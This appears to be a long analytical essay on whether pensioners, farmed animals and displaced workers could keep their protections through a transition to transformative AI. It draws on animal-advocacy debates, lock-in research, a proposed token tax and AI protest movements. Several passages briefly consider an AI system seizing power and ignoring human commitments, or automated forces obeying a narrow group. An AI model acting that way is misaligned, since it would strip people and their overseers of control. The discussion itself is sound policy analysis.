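Pensioners have no labour to withhold, but they have a lot of votes. In July 2024 Britain's new Labour government took a winter heating payment away from about 10 million of them to save money. Labour did badly in local elections the following May, and in June it restored the payment to about nine million. The political scientist Andrea Campbell argued in *How Policies Make Citizens* (2003) that Social Security, the US public pension, helped make older Americans unusually active in politics by giving them money, free time and a benefit to defend.

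Pensioners also receive sympathy that other groups may lack, since most voters have older relatives and hope to grow old themselves. People living on a state income after the transition might have even broader support, because nearly everybody would be in the same position.

But votes protect pensioners only if the government they elect controls the money. Greece cut pensions repeatedly after 2010, when it needed loans from other European countries and the International Monetary Fund. In July 2015, 61% of Greek voters rejected the lenders' terms in a referendum. Just over a week later, their government accepted terms at least as harsh, which included further cuts to pension spending.

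Hens can't vote, so their advocates have relied on shoppers, investors and voters. The Open Wing Alliance, a coalition of animal welfare groups that tracks cage-free pledges, reported in 2024 that companies had met 89% of the pledges due by the end of 2023. This is a better record than Chick-fil-A's retreat might suggest. However, the figure leaves out the many large companies that had given themselves until 2025, and it counts a small bakery's pledge the same as a supermarket chain's.

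The share of hens kept outside cages is a better measure. In the United States, it rose from little more than a tenth of the laying flock in 2016 to about two fifths in 2024. Laws account for part of the increase. In 2018 nearly 63% of Californian voters supported a law banning the sale of eggs from caged hens, and in 2023 the Supreme Court rejected pork producers' challenge to the same law.

Cage-free eggs cost only a few cents more each to produce, yet some companies still look for a way out. In a discussion of *A shallow review of what transformative AI means for animal welfare* (2025), which he wrote with Lizka Vaintrob, Ben West said that a rise of about 40% in egg prices had been enough for companies to feel justified in abandoning their pledges. He thought the replacement of a company's entire management by robots would be an even better excuse. (How far campaigners should discount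 such pledges is a separate question.)

### What made these victories possible

In all these cases, somebody with power either cared about the cause or needed people who did. If power remained distributed after the transition, advocates could look for allies among millions of people, but those allies would be useful only as long as companies and governments depended on them. If a small group held power, the only useful allies would be its members and anybody they still needed. The aristocrats who gave way in 1807 had kept most people from voting, but they were afraid of unrest and wanted to look legitimate. Rulers with an automated army might not care whether they looked legitimate.

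Whoever makes the decision must also lose little by conceding, even if the country loses a lot. British landowners kept their estates and their seats in Parliament after abolition, and slave owners received £20 million in compensation, while the people they had enslaved received nothing. An all-powerful ruler would likewise consider what he himself stood to lose. He might feed everybody but forbid them to hold meetings, even though the meetings would harm him only if people turned against him. When power is distributed, competition can make a reform more expensive, as it did for British sugar producers when rivals in Cuba and Brazil went on buying slaves.

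Economic growth could make many concessions more affordable. Michael St Jules, commenting on Xia and Taylor's *How could AI affect different animal advocacy interventions?* (2025), argued that in a much richer world, higher animal welfare would cost so little that advocates would get it almost for free. Suppose cage-free eggs cost a household an extra £20 a year. That is 0.1% of a £20,000 income but only 0.01% of a £200,000 income. But many people who can easily afford better eggs still buy the cheapest ones, so a low price may not be enough without campaigns or changes in the law.

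If machines did all the work, people would be in greater danger of neglect than of exploitation. Enslaved people and caged hens needed others to stop exploiting them, but people whose work was no longer needed would depend on others to bear the cost of their income, land and energy year after year. The closest comparison is pensioners, who also need others to keep paying them and have relied heavily on their votes.

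Advocates also need access to decision-makers. The abolitionists had about 30 committed supporters in the House of Commons. One of them, William Wilberforce, could introduce bill after bill because the prime minister, William Pitt, allowed it and voted for them. A single ruler's staff or AI adviser could shut out every campaigner at once. If many people held power, no one could shut campaigners out everywhere, but campaigners would have to compete for attention. Xia and Taylor think lobbying may still depend on personal contacts and trust, which the farming industry has more of than animal advocates.

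Finally, somebody has to enforce a victory. Slave traders avoided British patrols by sailing under another country's flag, and an average of 525,000 enslaved people a decade still crossed the Atlantic between 1811 and 1850. Martinez's *Slave Trade on Trial* gives much of the credit for ending the trade to treaties that international and national courts enforced. Naval force also mattered. Brazil agreed in 1826 to stop importing slaves, but it enforced the ban only after the Royal Navy entered its harbours and burned slave ships in 1850. When power was spread across many countries, the abolitionists needed the world's strongest navy on their side. No one could enforce a ban on a single global ruler, even though that ruler could easily enforce one on everybody else.

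AI might make some enforcement cheaper. Xia and Taylor suggest it could analyse video from farms to check whether companies keep their promises. Companies would have to provide the footage, voluntarily or by law, and somebody would have to punish violations. Companies could also use their own monitoring to argue that hens are healthy enough in cages, and might choose the measurements that made them look best.

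### Would anyone still farm animals?

Animal advocates have argued more directly than most people about what a group without leverage can expect after transformative AI, and they disagree even about whether farmed animals will still exist.

*Transformative AI and Animals* (Xia, 2025) describes a society in which AI does most of the work and people live comfortably on a basic income. It presents this as an exploration rather than a forecast, and gives several reasons why animal farming might continue. The technology that makes meat substitutes cheaper could make farmed meat cheaper too, until hardly anyone chose between them on price. People might defend farms as part of their culture. Governments and companies could be slow to replace existing farms, and farming companies might use their political influence to stay important even when they no longer needed the profits. People with plenty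 of entertainment might stop thinking about animals. However, advocates would have much more time to campaign, although their opponents would too.

Vaintrob and West expect technology to make farmed animals obsolete, much as tractors replaced oxen. They think any remaining animals would exist mostly because people liked them or valued nature, so advocates who want to influence that world should pay more attention to wild animals. They spent only two or three days on their review and describe its conclusions as best guesses.

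The history of horses partly supports them. The United States had about 26 million horses and mules around 1915 and only about 3 million by 1960. The number of horses has since recovered to more than 6 million, mostly for sport and leisure. But people who eat chicken may care whether it came from a chicken, whereas a farmer who bought a tractor cared only about getting the field ploughed. Governments can also keep an industry alive after demand falls. Vaintrob and West worry that laws like those under which the US Department of Agriculture buys surplus farm products could keep farms running even if nobody wanted the meat.

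Lewis Bollard, who runs a large grant programme for farm animal welfare, questioned whether the future would be so unfamiliar. He listed six possibilities for 2050 and asked whether McDonald's cage-free policy would still matter in each. He thought it would not if people had uploaded their minds to computers, stopped eating eggs or lost interest in McDonald's. But it would if McDonald's survived a radical change, AGI turned out to be no more disruptive than the internet, or nobody built AGI. He didn't see why McDonald's would drop the policy just because it had dismissed its staff. West replied that a world able to run McDonald's without people would probably soon invent something more profitable than battery cages, and possibly even crueller.

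The forum post that sees no middle ground between an AI slowdown and superintelligence rejects Xia's scenario altogether. It disputes the idea that AI could perfect meat grown from cells while farming lobbyists kept getting it banned. It argues that an AI able to do every job could also do the lobbyists' and campaigners' jobs, and that today's laws and political alliances might not last. Michael Dickens similarly told Bollard that McDonald's would have been unimaginable a thousand years ago and that AI could bring as much change within a decade. St Jules answered that most of the same people would still be alive after ten years, with much the same tastes. He suspects that cultures change mainly because older generations die.

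St Jules argues persuasively about what people would want to eat, but assumes that they would still be in charge. Dickens doubts this, and gave a 50% chance that everyone will be dead by 2050 and almost no chance that AGI will resemble the internet. Another commenter, zdgroff, thought it more likely than not that AGI's effects would either take more than ten years to arrive or be less radical than many expect. These are personal guesses, and nobody has a good way to check them yet.

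A recognisable world could also matter even if it lasted only a few years. Farmers kill more than 70 billion chickens a year, most of them only weeks old, so a transition lasting five years would affect hundreds of billions of birds.

### The Warsaw wargame

In September 2025, 19 leaders of the animal movement met in Warsaw to play out such a transition. Sentient Futures' *AGI × Animals Wargame* describes the exercise, which the organisation adapted from a game about a race to build advanced AI. Pairs of players took the roles of governments, AI companies, farming companies, makers of meat substitutes, advocates, funders and the media, and negotiated for three hours over four rounds.

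The game's scenario began in January 2029, when China was introducing an automated system for raising caged chickens, both domestically and in parts of Africa. American companies announced AGI after the second round. Advocates campaigned against the Chinese system in Africa, but it supplied cheap food and few consumers listened. In the first round, the US government banned meat grown from cells, which halted the industry's progress there. The government later stripped some advocacy groups of their tax-exempt status. Wherever players feared war or rising prices, they put food supplies ahead of animal welfare. The game ended with the United States and China close to a world war.

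Advocates had some success when they or their allies had something to offer or withhold. After the European Union refused to import the Chinese chicken, China offered a cage-free version to gain access to the market. Sympathetic employees of AI companies became rich and donated hundreds of millions of dollars. Vegan employees at one company went on strike over its work for animal farming and briefly succeeded. Then AGI made them replaceable, and the US government ordered the company to fire them.

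A three-hour game can't show that normal campaigning would lose its power, although one participant concluded that it "lost all potency". The organisers call their starting scenario amateur and say they did not mean the results as predictions. Another participant thought the players representing animal groups had arrived without a proper strategy. Earlier versions also ended in conflict between the United States and China, but that adds little evidence because they all descended from the same game about an AI race. The employees lost their strike because the game assumed AGI could replace them immediately, and nobody yet knows how quickly a real company could do that.

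## Can gains made before the transition survive it?

Vaintrob and West argue that most of the methods animal advocates use today will stop working once AI has transformed the world, and that much of what those methods have already won will stop mattering. An AI system that seized power could ignore companies' pledges and governments' promises. Even without a takeover, a company that made a pledge might disappear, or the practice it had promised to end might disappear first. They therefore advise advocates to count benefits after the transition as roughly zero unless there is a specific reason to expect them to last. Workers with good contracts and citizens with a vote also can't assume that these protections will last.

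### How long a pledge stays relevant

An earlier analysis of the charity Anima International's work in Poland estimated how likely a company's commitment was to remain relevant over time, with a median of 37 years. Vaintrob and West drew a new curve that allowed for AI, and the median fell to nine years. They call their curve oversimplified and don't strongly endorse it.

They also suggest a simpler rule, in which a gain has a 10% chance of becoming obsolete each year. Its chance of surviving t years is then 0.9^t, which reaches one half when

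t = ln 0.5 / ln 0.9 ≈ 6.6 years

A flat yearly risk of 10% is therefore higher than the average risk implied by their nine-year curve, which is about 7.4% a year over the first nine years. The difference may arise because a gain lasts nine full years on average at a flat 10%, although they describe nine as the median. The table assumes that the yearly risk never changes.

| Years after the win | Chance of survival if the median is 37 years | If the median is 9 years | If the risk is 10% a year |
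|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 91% | 68% | 59% |
| 10 | 83% | 46% | 35% |
| 20 | 69% | 21% | 12% |
| 40 | 47% | 5% | 1% |

The choice of rate can change which of two campaigns does more good. Suppose a quick campaign would help 100 hens a year from next year, and a slow one would help 200 a year from the eighth year. The slow campaign does about 75% more good than the quick one with a median of 37 years, but slightly less at a 10% yearly risk.

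Some advocates reply that the future could contain so many animals that even a tiny chance of helping them outweighs everything else. Vaintrob and West reject this because trying to help a world nobody understands could just as easily do harm. For example, an AI system trained to hold fixed beliefs about how farmers should treat hens might keep farms going after people had lost interest in eggs.

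A constant yearly risk makes every gain temporary, but the risk may not be constant. Most of the danger could come during the transition, and gains that survived those years might be safer than they are today.

### Why some things could last for a very long time

In *AGI and Lock-in* (2022), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that advanced AI could preserve a detailed set of goals and pursue them competently for millions of years, because computers can copy information without changing it. No human institution has managed this. After a dictator dies, his heirs may quarrel and officials may reinterpret what he wanted. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* notes that religions and political institutions have lasted for centuries partly because people could copy their scriptures and constitutions word for word, but people still had to agree on what the words meant.

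Lock-in is a state of affairs that, once reached, persists for a very long time and resists change. Finnveden and his co-authors define the moment of lock-in as the point when there is a sharp fall in uncertainty about how something will turn out in the long run. Path dependence is a broader idea, in which an early event that could easily have gone differently continues to affect what happens later.

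Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay by the philosopher William MacAskill, describes how a government that dominated the world could lock in a constitution. The government would train an AI system to enforce the text, make every military and police system obey it, and store copies in several places. If a newer system's interpretation seemed to drift, officials could start up the original and ask it. MacAskill compares this to asking the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton what the US Constitution means, instead of leaving the Supreme Court to interpret it.

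Two countries could bind themselves to a treaty in a similar way, if each could verify that the other's armed forces obeyed it. Verifying this would require understanding how AI systems work inside much better than anyone does now.

Even a short period of security might be enough to secure longer ones. Forethought imagines a world government that is likely to keep power for ten years, uses that time to secure another twenty, and uses those twenty to secure forty more. If, to use invented numbers, the government has a 10% chance of losing power in the first period and halves the risk in each later one, it has about an 81% chance of never losing power. If the risk stayed at 10% in every period, its chance of still holding power would fall below half after seven periods.

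Citizens could benefit from the same process. If they kept the vote for another ten years, they could use it to put automated forces under an independent court, which would make the next twenty years safer.

MacAskill suggests that America's founders may turn out to have influenced the very distant future, if the United States wins the race to superintelligence and builds AI institutions on liberal principles. But their constitution protected slavery. It stopped Congress from banning the import of enslaved people before 1808, and ruled out any amendment to allow an earlier ban. That restriction expired, but an AI system enforcing the rest of the 1787 text could have preserved slavery indefinitely.

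Holden Karnofsky, who helped found the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, has argued that this century could shape all later ones. In *Weak point in "most important century"*, published on Cold Takes, he names lock-in as a weak point in that argument and calls his earlier discussion of it "pretty hand-wavy".

The argument shows that people who control powerful AI could make something last, but they would decide what. A movement's gains would benefit from that power only if those people valued the gains or were bound by rules that already included them.

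### What could carry over?

Some gains have outlasted the jobs that gave workers the power to win them. Vaintrob and West mention dockworkers who kept receiving payments under their contracts after machines replaced them. In 1960, dockworkers on the American west coast agreed to let employers bring in labour-saving machinery in return for about $29 million over five and a half years, which funded early retirement and guaranteed wages. The deal held because courts would enforce it and the remaining dockworkers could still strike.

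| Gain | What might preserve it | Who could undo it |
|---|---|---|
| A constitutional right | Courts, and forces that carry out their rulings | A ruler who controls the forces, or a majority big enough to amend the text |
| A treaty | Other countries that would retaliate | Any member strong enough to leave |
| Citizens' shares in AI companies | Property law | The government, or citizens who sell |
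| Written rules for AI systems | Developers who reuse them to train new systems | The developer, a government that can give it orders, or anyone who retrains a copy |
| Public values | Families, schools and longer lives | Whoever controls what people hear, or designs the minds that come next |
| A standing organisation | Money, skilled staff and loyal members | A government that bans it, or donors and members who leave |

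In *The Endurance of National Constitutions* (2009), Zachary Elkins, Tom Ginsburg and James Melton found that the typical national constitution since 1789 had lasted only about 19 years. If the risk of failure were constant, it would be about 3.6% a year, which is higher than the original estimate for Polish egg pledges.

Countries tend to leave treaties when they feel threatened. In 1997 campaigners won a treaty banning anti-personnel landmines. After Russia invaded Ukraine, five member countries that border or fear Russia decided they might need the mines. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania left the treaty in December 2025, and Finland and Poland followed early in 2026. An AI race could give governments a similar reason to abandon limits on automated weapons.

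A government can cancel its citizens' shares in AI companies, but citizens may also lose them by selling. In 1992 Russia began giving every citizen a voucher to exchange for shares in state companies. Many people were poor and unsure what the vouchers were worth, so they sold them cheaply, and a small number of buyers gained control of valuable businesses. A law could prevent people from selling their AI shares, but they could later be persuaded to vote for its repeal.

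The written rules that developers use to train AI systems are easier to change than any of these. Vaintrob and West say such rules might still last, because developers may keep using similar training methods and already use current models to produce training material for later ones. A rule is more likely to survive if it does little harm to the developer's business. One that made a chatbot refuse to give veal recipes would annoy customers, and the developer would probably remove it.

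Values can survive enormous economic changes. In *Persecution Perpetuated* (2012), Nico Voigtländer and Hans-Joachim Voth found that German towns whose people had murdered Jews during the Black Death were more antisemitic in the 1920s and 1930s. The link was weaker in towns with a history of long-distance trade. Some of the hatred apparently passed from parents to children, even though almost everything about how people in these towns earned a living changed over those 600 years.

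AI could make values persist even longer. Forethought notes that ideas often change because older people die, and that this kind of change might stop if people lived indefinitely or chose their children's beliefs. That would help a movement that had already persuaded most people, but one that had persuaded only the young might remain a minority forever.

An organisation can outlive its original purpose. The March of Dimes, an American charity, raised money to fight polio from 1938. After a vaccine arrived in 1955, it kept its network of volunteers and turned to preventing birth defects. Vaintrob and West are somewhat less pessimistic about flexible groups and general research on strategy, because both might be useful before and after the transition. A group whose only skill is negotiating with egg buyers has less that would remain useful.

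### Can anyone protect the balance of power itself?

The survival of nearly everything in the table depends on who can undo it, so some proposals aim to keep that ability from being concentrated among a few people.

Releasing the weights of capable AI models would give many people access to them, and it would be one of the hardest measures to reverse because developers can't recall weights once they have released them. But released models become outdated, and if companies stopped releasing new ones, a movement could soon be using an old model against opponents with a far better one. Access through a company's servers is even less secure, because the company can cut people off at any time.

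Transparency laws would make it harder to build an AI system secretly loyal to its owners. In September 2025 California passed a law requiring the largest AI developers to publish their safety plans, report serious incidents and protect employees who raise concerns. That December President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. Disclosures are useful only while somebody can act on them, but journalists and rival politicians can keep using the information after the law is no longer in force.

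Developers could also train AI to obey the law, so that automated soldiers and officials would refuse illegal orders, as human ones sometimes do. Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues propose this in *Law-Following AI* (2025) and consider it especially important for AI that works for governments. Such training would help against a general who simply ordered his automated soldiers to surround the parliament.

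Training AI systems to obey the law would help less against somebody who took control of lawmaking first. In March 1933 the German parliament passed the Enabling Act, which let Hitler's cabinet make laws without parliament, including laws that departed from the constitution. The Nazis had arrested many opposition members, and stormtroopers stood in the chamber during the vote. An AI system trained to obey the law would have had to decide whether the vote was valid. If it had deferred to the government's lawyers, it would have carried out the laws the cabinet went on to make.

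### Taxing AI while voters still matter

*Position* proposes that parliaments pass a token tax while they still have reasons to. Tokens are the pieces of text that an AI model reads and writes, and companies already charge customers by the token. With a 10% tax, a company that billed a customer $1 would owe the government 10 cents.

The need for new revenue follows from a formula by the economists Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood. The most that a government can raise by taxing work, as a share of national income, is

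(1 − α) / (1 + ε(1 − α))

Here α is the share of income that goes to owners of capital, and ε describes how strongly taxable earnings respond to the tax. If ε is 0.5, the government can raise at most 46% of national income when workers receive 60% of income, and at most 9.5% when they receive 10%.

A token tax would apply where the customer is, so a company could not avoid Greek tax on its Greek customers by moving its computers to a tax haven. Countries without AI companies could raise money too. The firms that rent out computing power would check the number of tokens. If they couldn't, the AI company would either pay a standard rate based on typical use or let auditors inspect its model. Nobody has yet found a reliable way to check the number of tokens or set the standard rate, so *Position* concedes that inspection would be necessary for now.

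A firm that ran an open model on its own chips could escape the tax unless officials found the chips. Measures to spread power can therefore conflict, because AI becomes harder to tax as more people can run it themselves.

The tax also has a timing problem. *Position* suggests phasing it in only when AI profits become transformative, to avoid driving developers abroad. Parliament could pass the law now and have it take effect automatically once profits reached a set level. But companies would then have years to lobby for its repeal, and they would be richest just before it took effect.

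Foreign governments could interfere as well. In June 2025 Canada dropped a tax on large technology companies after President Trump broke off trade talks over it. Countries acting together would be harder to intimidate, and the European Union passed its AI and data protection laws despite American opposition.

Even a well-enforced token tax might not work for long. It would apply to sales to final customers but not to sales between businesses, which suits an economy where people are the main consumers. If AI companies eventually traded mostly with one another, the tax would miss most of the economy. *Position* sets that possibility aside because it arises only in the most extreme forecasts.

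### Would the tax just strengthen governments?

A token tax could move power from companies to the government without giving any to the public, because it would give the government an income that doesn't depend on people's work, as oil does in rentier states.

People's spending on AI would not give them much leverage over the government. Suppose the state pays a citizen 1,000 a month and she spends 200 of it on AI services. A 10% tax on that spending returns 20 to the state. A government that wanted more money would do better to cut her payment than to keep her happy so that she goes on spending.

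Enforcement could also give officials a powerful means of control. To find companies that run their own models, *Position* recommends research on an international register of advanced chips and on hardware that tracks how those chips are used. The same records could show a government which newspapers, unions or opposition parties had their own AI and where they kept it.

Leaving the money with AI companies is also dangerous, because they could use it to buy influence over the same government. A safer tax would keep either side from dominating the other. For example, the law could divide the revenue among local governments, citizens and a separate fund, and let officials search the chip register only with a judge's permission. These protections could also be repealed, but several groups would lose money and so have a reason to oppose it.

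### Will people fight back?

Most of these measures need public pressure behind them. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues that scenarios of gradual disempowerment describe how AI's effects reinforce one another but largely leave out people who notice what is happening and organise to stop it. He uses the term "social singularity" for a sudden social upheaval that people's expectations of advanced AI could cause before the technology arrives. If enough people feared that AI would replace them, they might prevent it from doing so.

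Believing that something will happen can help cause it. In a bank run, customers withdraw their money because they think the bank is about to fail, and this can make even a sound bank fail. A forecast that AI will make workers powerless could have the opposite effect, by alarming people enough that they prevent it from coming true.

Jedlička expects societies to divide. People whose jobs and investments depend on AI would defend it, and people who had lost work or freedom would oppose it. Many of the workers at risk are skilled professionals, who may be better at organising than the textile workers and farm labourers of the past. He also expects the outcome to differ between the United States, Europe and China, which have different institutions.

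His historical examples give mixed support. The Luddites, English textile workers, smashed machines in 1811 and 1812. The government sent thousands of troops and made machine-breaking punishable by death. In the Swing Riots, which began in 1830, farm labourers destroyed threshing machines, and the authorities hanged 19 people and sent about 500 to Australia.

The Swing rioters may have achieved more than they intended. In *Democratization under the Threat of Revolution* (2015), Toke Aidt and Raphaël Franck found that English constituencies close to the riots became more likely to elect supporters of parliamentary reform in 1831. Parliament widened the electorate the next year. The rioters had no votes themselves, so their influence on the election came through voters who were afraid of them.

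Jedlička presents these comparisons as a guide to thinking, not as predictions. He accepts that a failed uprising could strengthen those in power, and that AI might spread quietly for years before unrest broke out. That delay could undermine his argument. If automated forces reduce a revolt's chance of success, as they do in the revolt model, people who wait until they are desperate may act too late. His criticism is strongest for the years when a revolt could still succeed.

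### Why the people harmed may stay divided

Illustrators who have already lost work to AI and accountants who may lose it in five years have an interest in helping each other. Park and Tegmark's *Divide-and-Conquer Dynamics in AI-Driven Disempowerment* (2023) uses game theory to explain why they might not help each other.

Their model describes a series of battles between a movement that wants to stop AI from replacing people and an opposing side that wants to deploy it freely. The movement has m separate parts, and its opponents have n. The opponents' total strength is s times the movement's. Each battle sets one part against another, and the stronger part is more likely to win. The fight continues until one side has been pushed all the way back. The movement's chance of winning overall is

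q = (1 − (sm/n)^m) / (1 − (sm/n)^(m+n))

(If sm = n, the chance is instead m/(m + n).) Suppose the opponents are four times as strong but split into ten parts, perhaps rival companies.

| Number of parts in the movement | Chance that it wins |
|---|---|
| 1 | 60% |
| 2 | 39% |
| 3 | 8% |
| 5 | 0.1% |

A united movement's high chance of winning depends heavily on its opponents being divided. If they united too, its chance would drop to 20%. Unity isn't always the best choice. If the two sides were equally strong and the opponents still had ten parts, a movement with five parts would win 97% of the time, because it could survive a few defeats, while a united one would win only 90% of the time. Park and Tegmark prove that unity is best when the opponents are strong enough.

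Each member then decides whether to pay for unity. Suppose supporting the illustrators would cost an accountant £1,000, merge two halves of the movement, and raise its chance of winning from 39% to 60%. If she discounts the future at 10% a year, the support is worth paying for as long as victory would bring her at least about £490 a year. At a discount rate of 50%, victory would have to bring her about £3,000 a year.

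Short-sightedness is one of five reasons she might stay out. She might also underestimate how much AI will hurt her, or think she will gain from it. She might believe the companies are too strong to stop, or so weak that the movement will win without her. With either of these last two beliefs, her £1,000 would seem to change nothing.

Park and Tegmark describe digital artists who dismissed AI images as clumsy in 2022 and were losing income to them a year later. They also give examples of companies dividing their critics. For example, the packaging industry helped create Keep America Beautiful, whose advertisements encouraged people to pick up litter, which drew attention away from campaigners who wanted companies to produce less packaging.

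The researchers chose these examples to fit the model, so they don't test it. The model also lets any member veto a merger, whereas real groups can join forces without waiting for everyone. But it does show a practical difficulty for campaigns, which have to convince people both that the danger is serious and that they can stop it. Evidence for the first claim can easily weaken the second.

### What AI protests have achieved

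The largest campaigns against AI development have mostly collected signatures. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from technology, published a letter asking companies to stop training more powerful models for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed, but no leading company stopped. In October 2025 the institute published a statement calling for a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it could be safe and the public supported it. More than 100,000 people signed, including left-wing and right-wing figures. The July 2026 letter from AI companies' staff had far fewer signatures, but the companies still needed the signers' work.

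Street protests have been much smaller. PauseAI, a group founded in 2023, wants an international agreement to halt the most dangerous development. About 60 people joined its protest outside Google DeepMind's London office in June 2025. They accused the company of releasing a model before publishing the safety information it had promised. Two months later, 60 British politicians made the same complaint in a public letter that PauseAI had organised. That September, a few activists went on hunger strike outside AI companies' offices. One, Guido Reichstadter, spent about a month outside Anthropic's, but the company did not agree to stop.

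Campaigns with narrower, more immediate aims have won more. Hollywood's screenwriters won limits on AI by striking. Local groups in the United States have fought data centres because of noise, water use and electricity bills. Data Center Watch, a research project that follows these disputes, estimated that opponents blocked $18 billion of projects and delayed another $46 billion between May 2024 and March 2025. Many of these opponents don't object to AI itself, and a company can often build elsewhere.

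In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. State officials from both parties, unions and children's safety groups had opposed the ban. Park and Tegmark recommend this sort of alliance. It succeeded partly because its members, who wanted different laws, only had to agree that states should be able to pass some.

There may be many more people to recruit. In a 2025 survey by the Pew Research Center, half of Americans said they felt more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI, and only 10% felt more excited. However, few of those who are concerned have joined anything. In August 2026 Jedlička still judged the protests too small to stop AI's spread, although he thought they could grow quickly if people connected AI with other grievances.

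### How long do movements need?

British campaigners took 20 years to end their country's slave trade and another 31 to free the people it had enslaved. In 1848, American women met at Seneca Falls to demand the vote, and the Constitution guaranteed it in 1920. Campaigns against nuclear testing grew after an American bomb contaminated a Japanese fishing boat in 1954, and nine years later the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to stop all but underground tests. The campaign to ban landmines began in 1992 and won a treaty within five years.

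These examples are all movements that won, so they leave out the many that never did. Their starting dates are also somewhat arbitrary. The fastest movements asked for less and could use organisations that already existed. The nuclear powers could still test underground, and the United States, Russia and China never joined the landmine treaty.

AI forecasts suggest there is enough time for only some of these campaigns. In July 2026, the median forecast on the prediction site Metaculus for the first general AI system was October 2032. Vaintrob and West expect little about the world to be the same by 2035. The AI researchers surveyed in 2023 gave even odds that AI could do every human task by 2047, which would leave about 20 years. A general AI system would take time to change the economy, so movements might have longer than the earliest of these dates suggests.

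A campaign that started at the end of 2026 would finish before 2032 if it moved as quickly as the landmine campaign, but near the end of the century if it moved as slowly as the campaign for women's votes. If the short forecasts are right, it therefore makes more sense for existing groups to press demands they can pursue immediately, such as public rules for AI in the army and police, than to try to build a mass movement from nothing.

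People also tend to organise after something has hurt them, when those who have lost their jobs no longer have any work to withhold.
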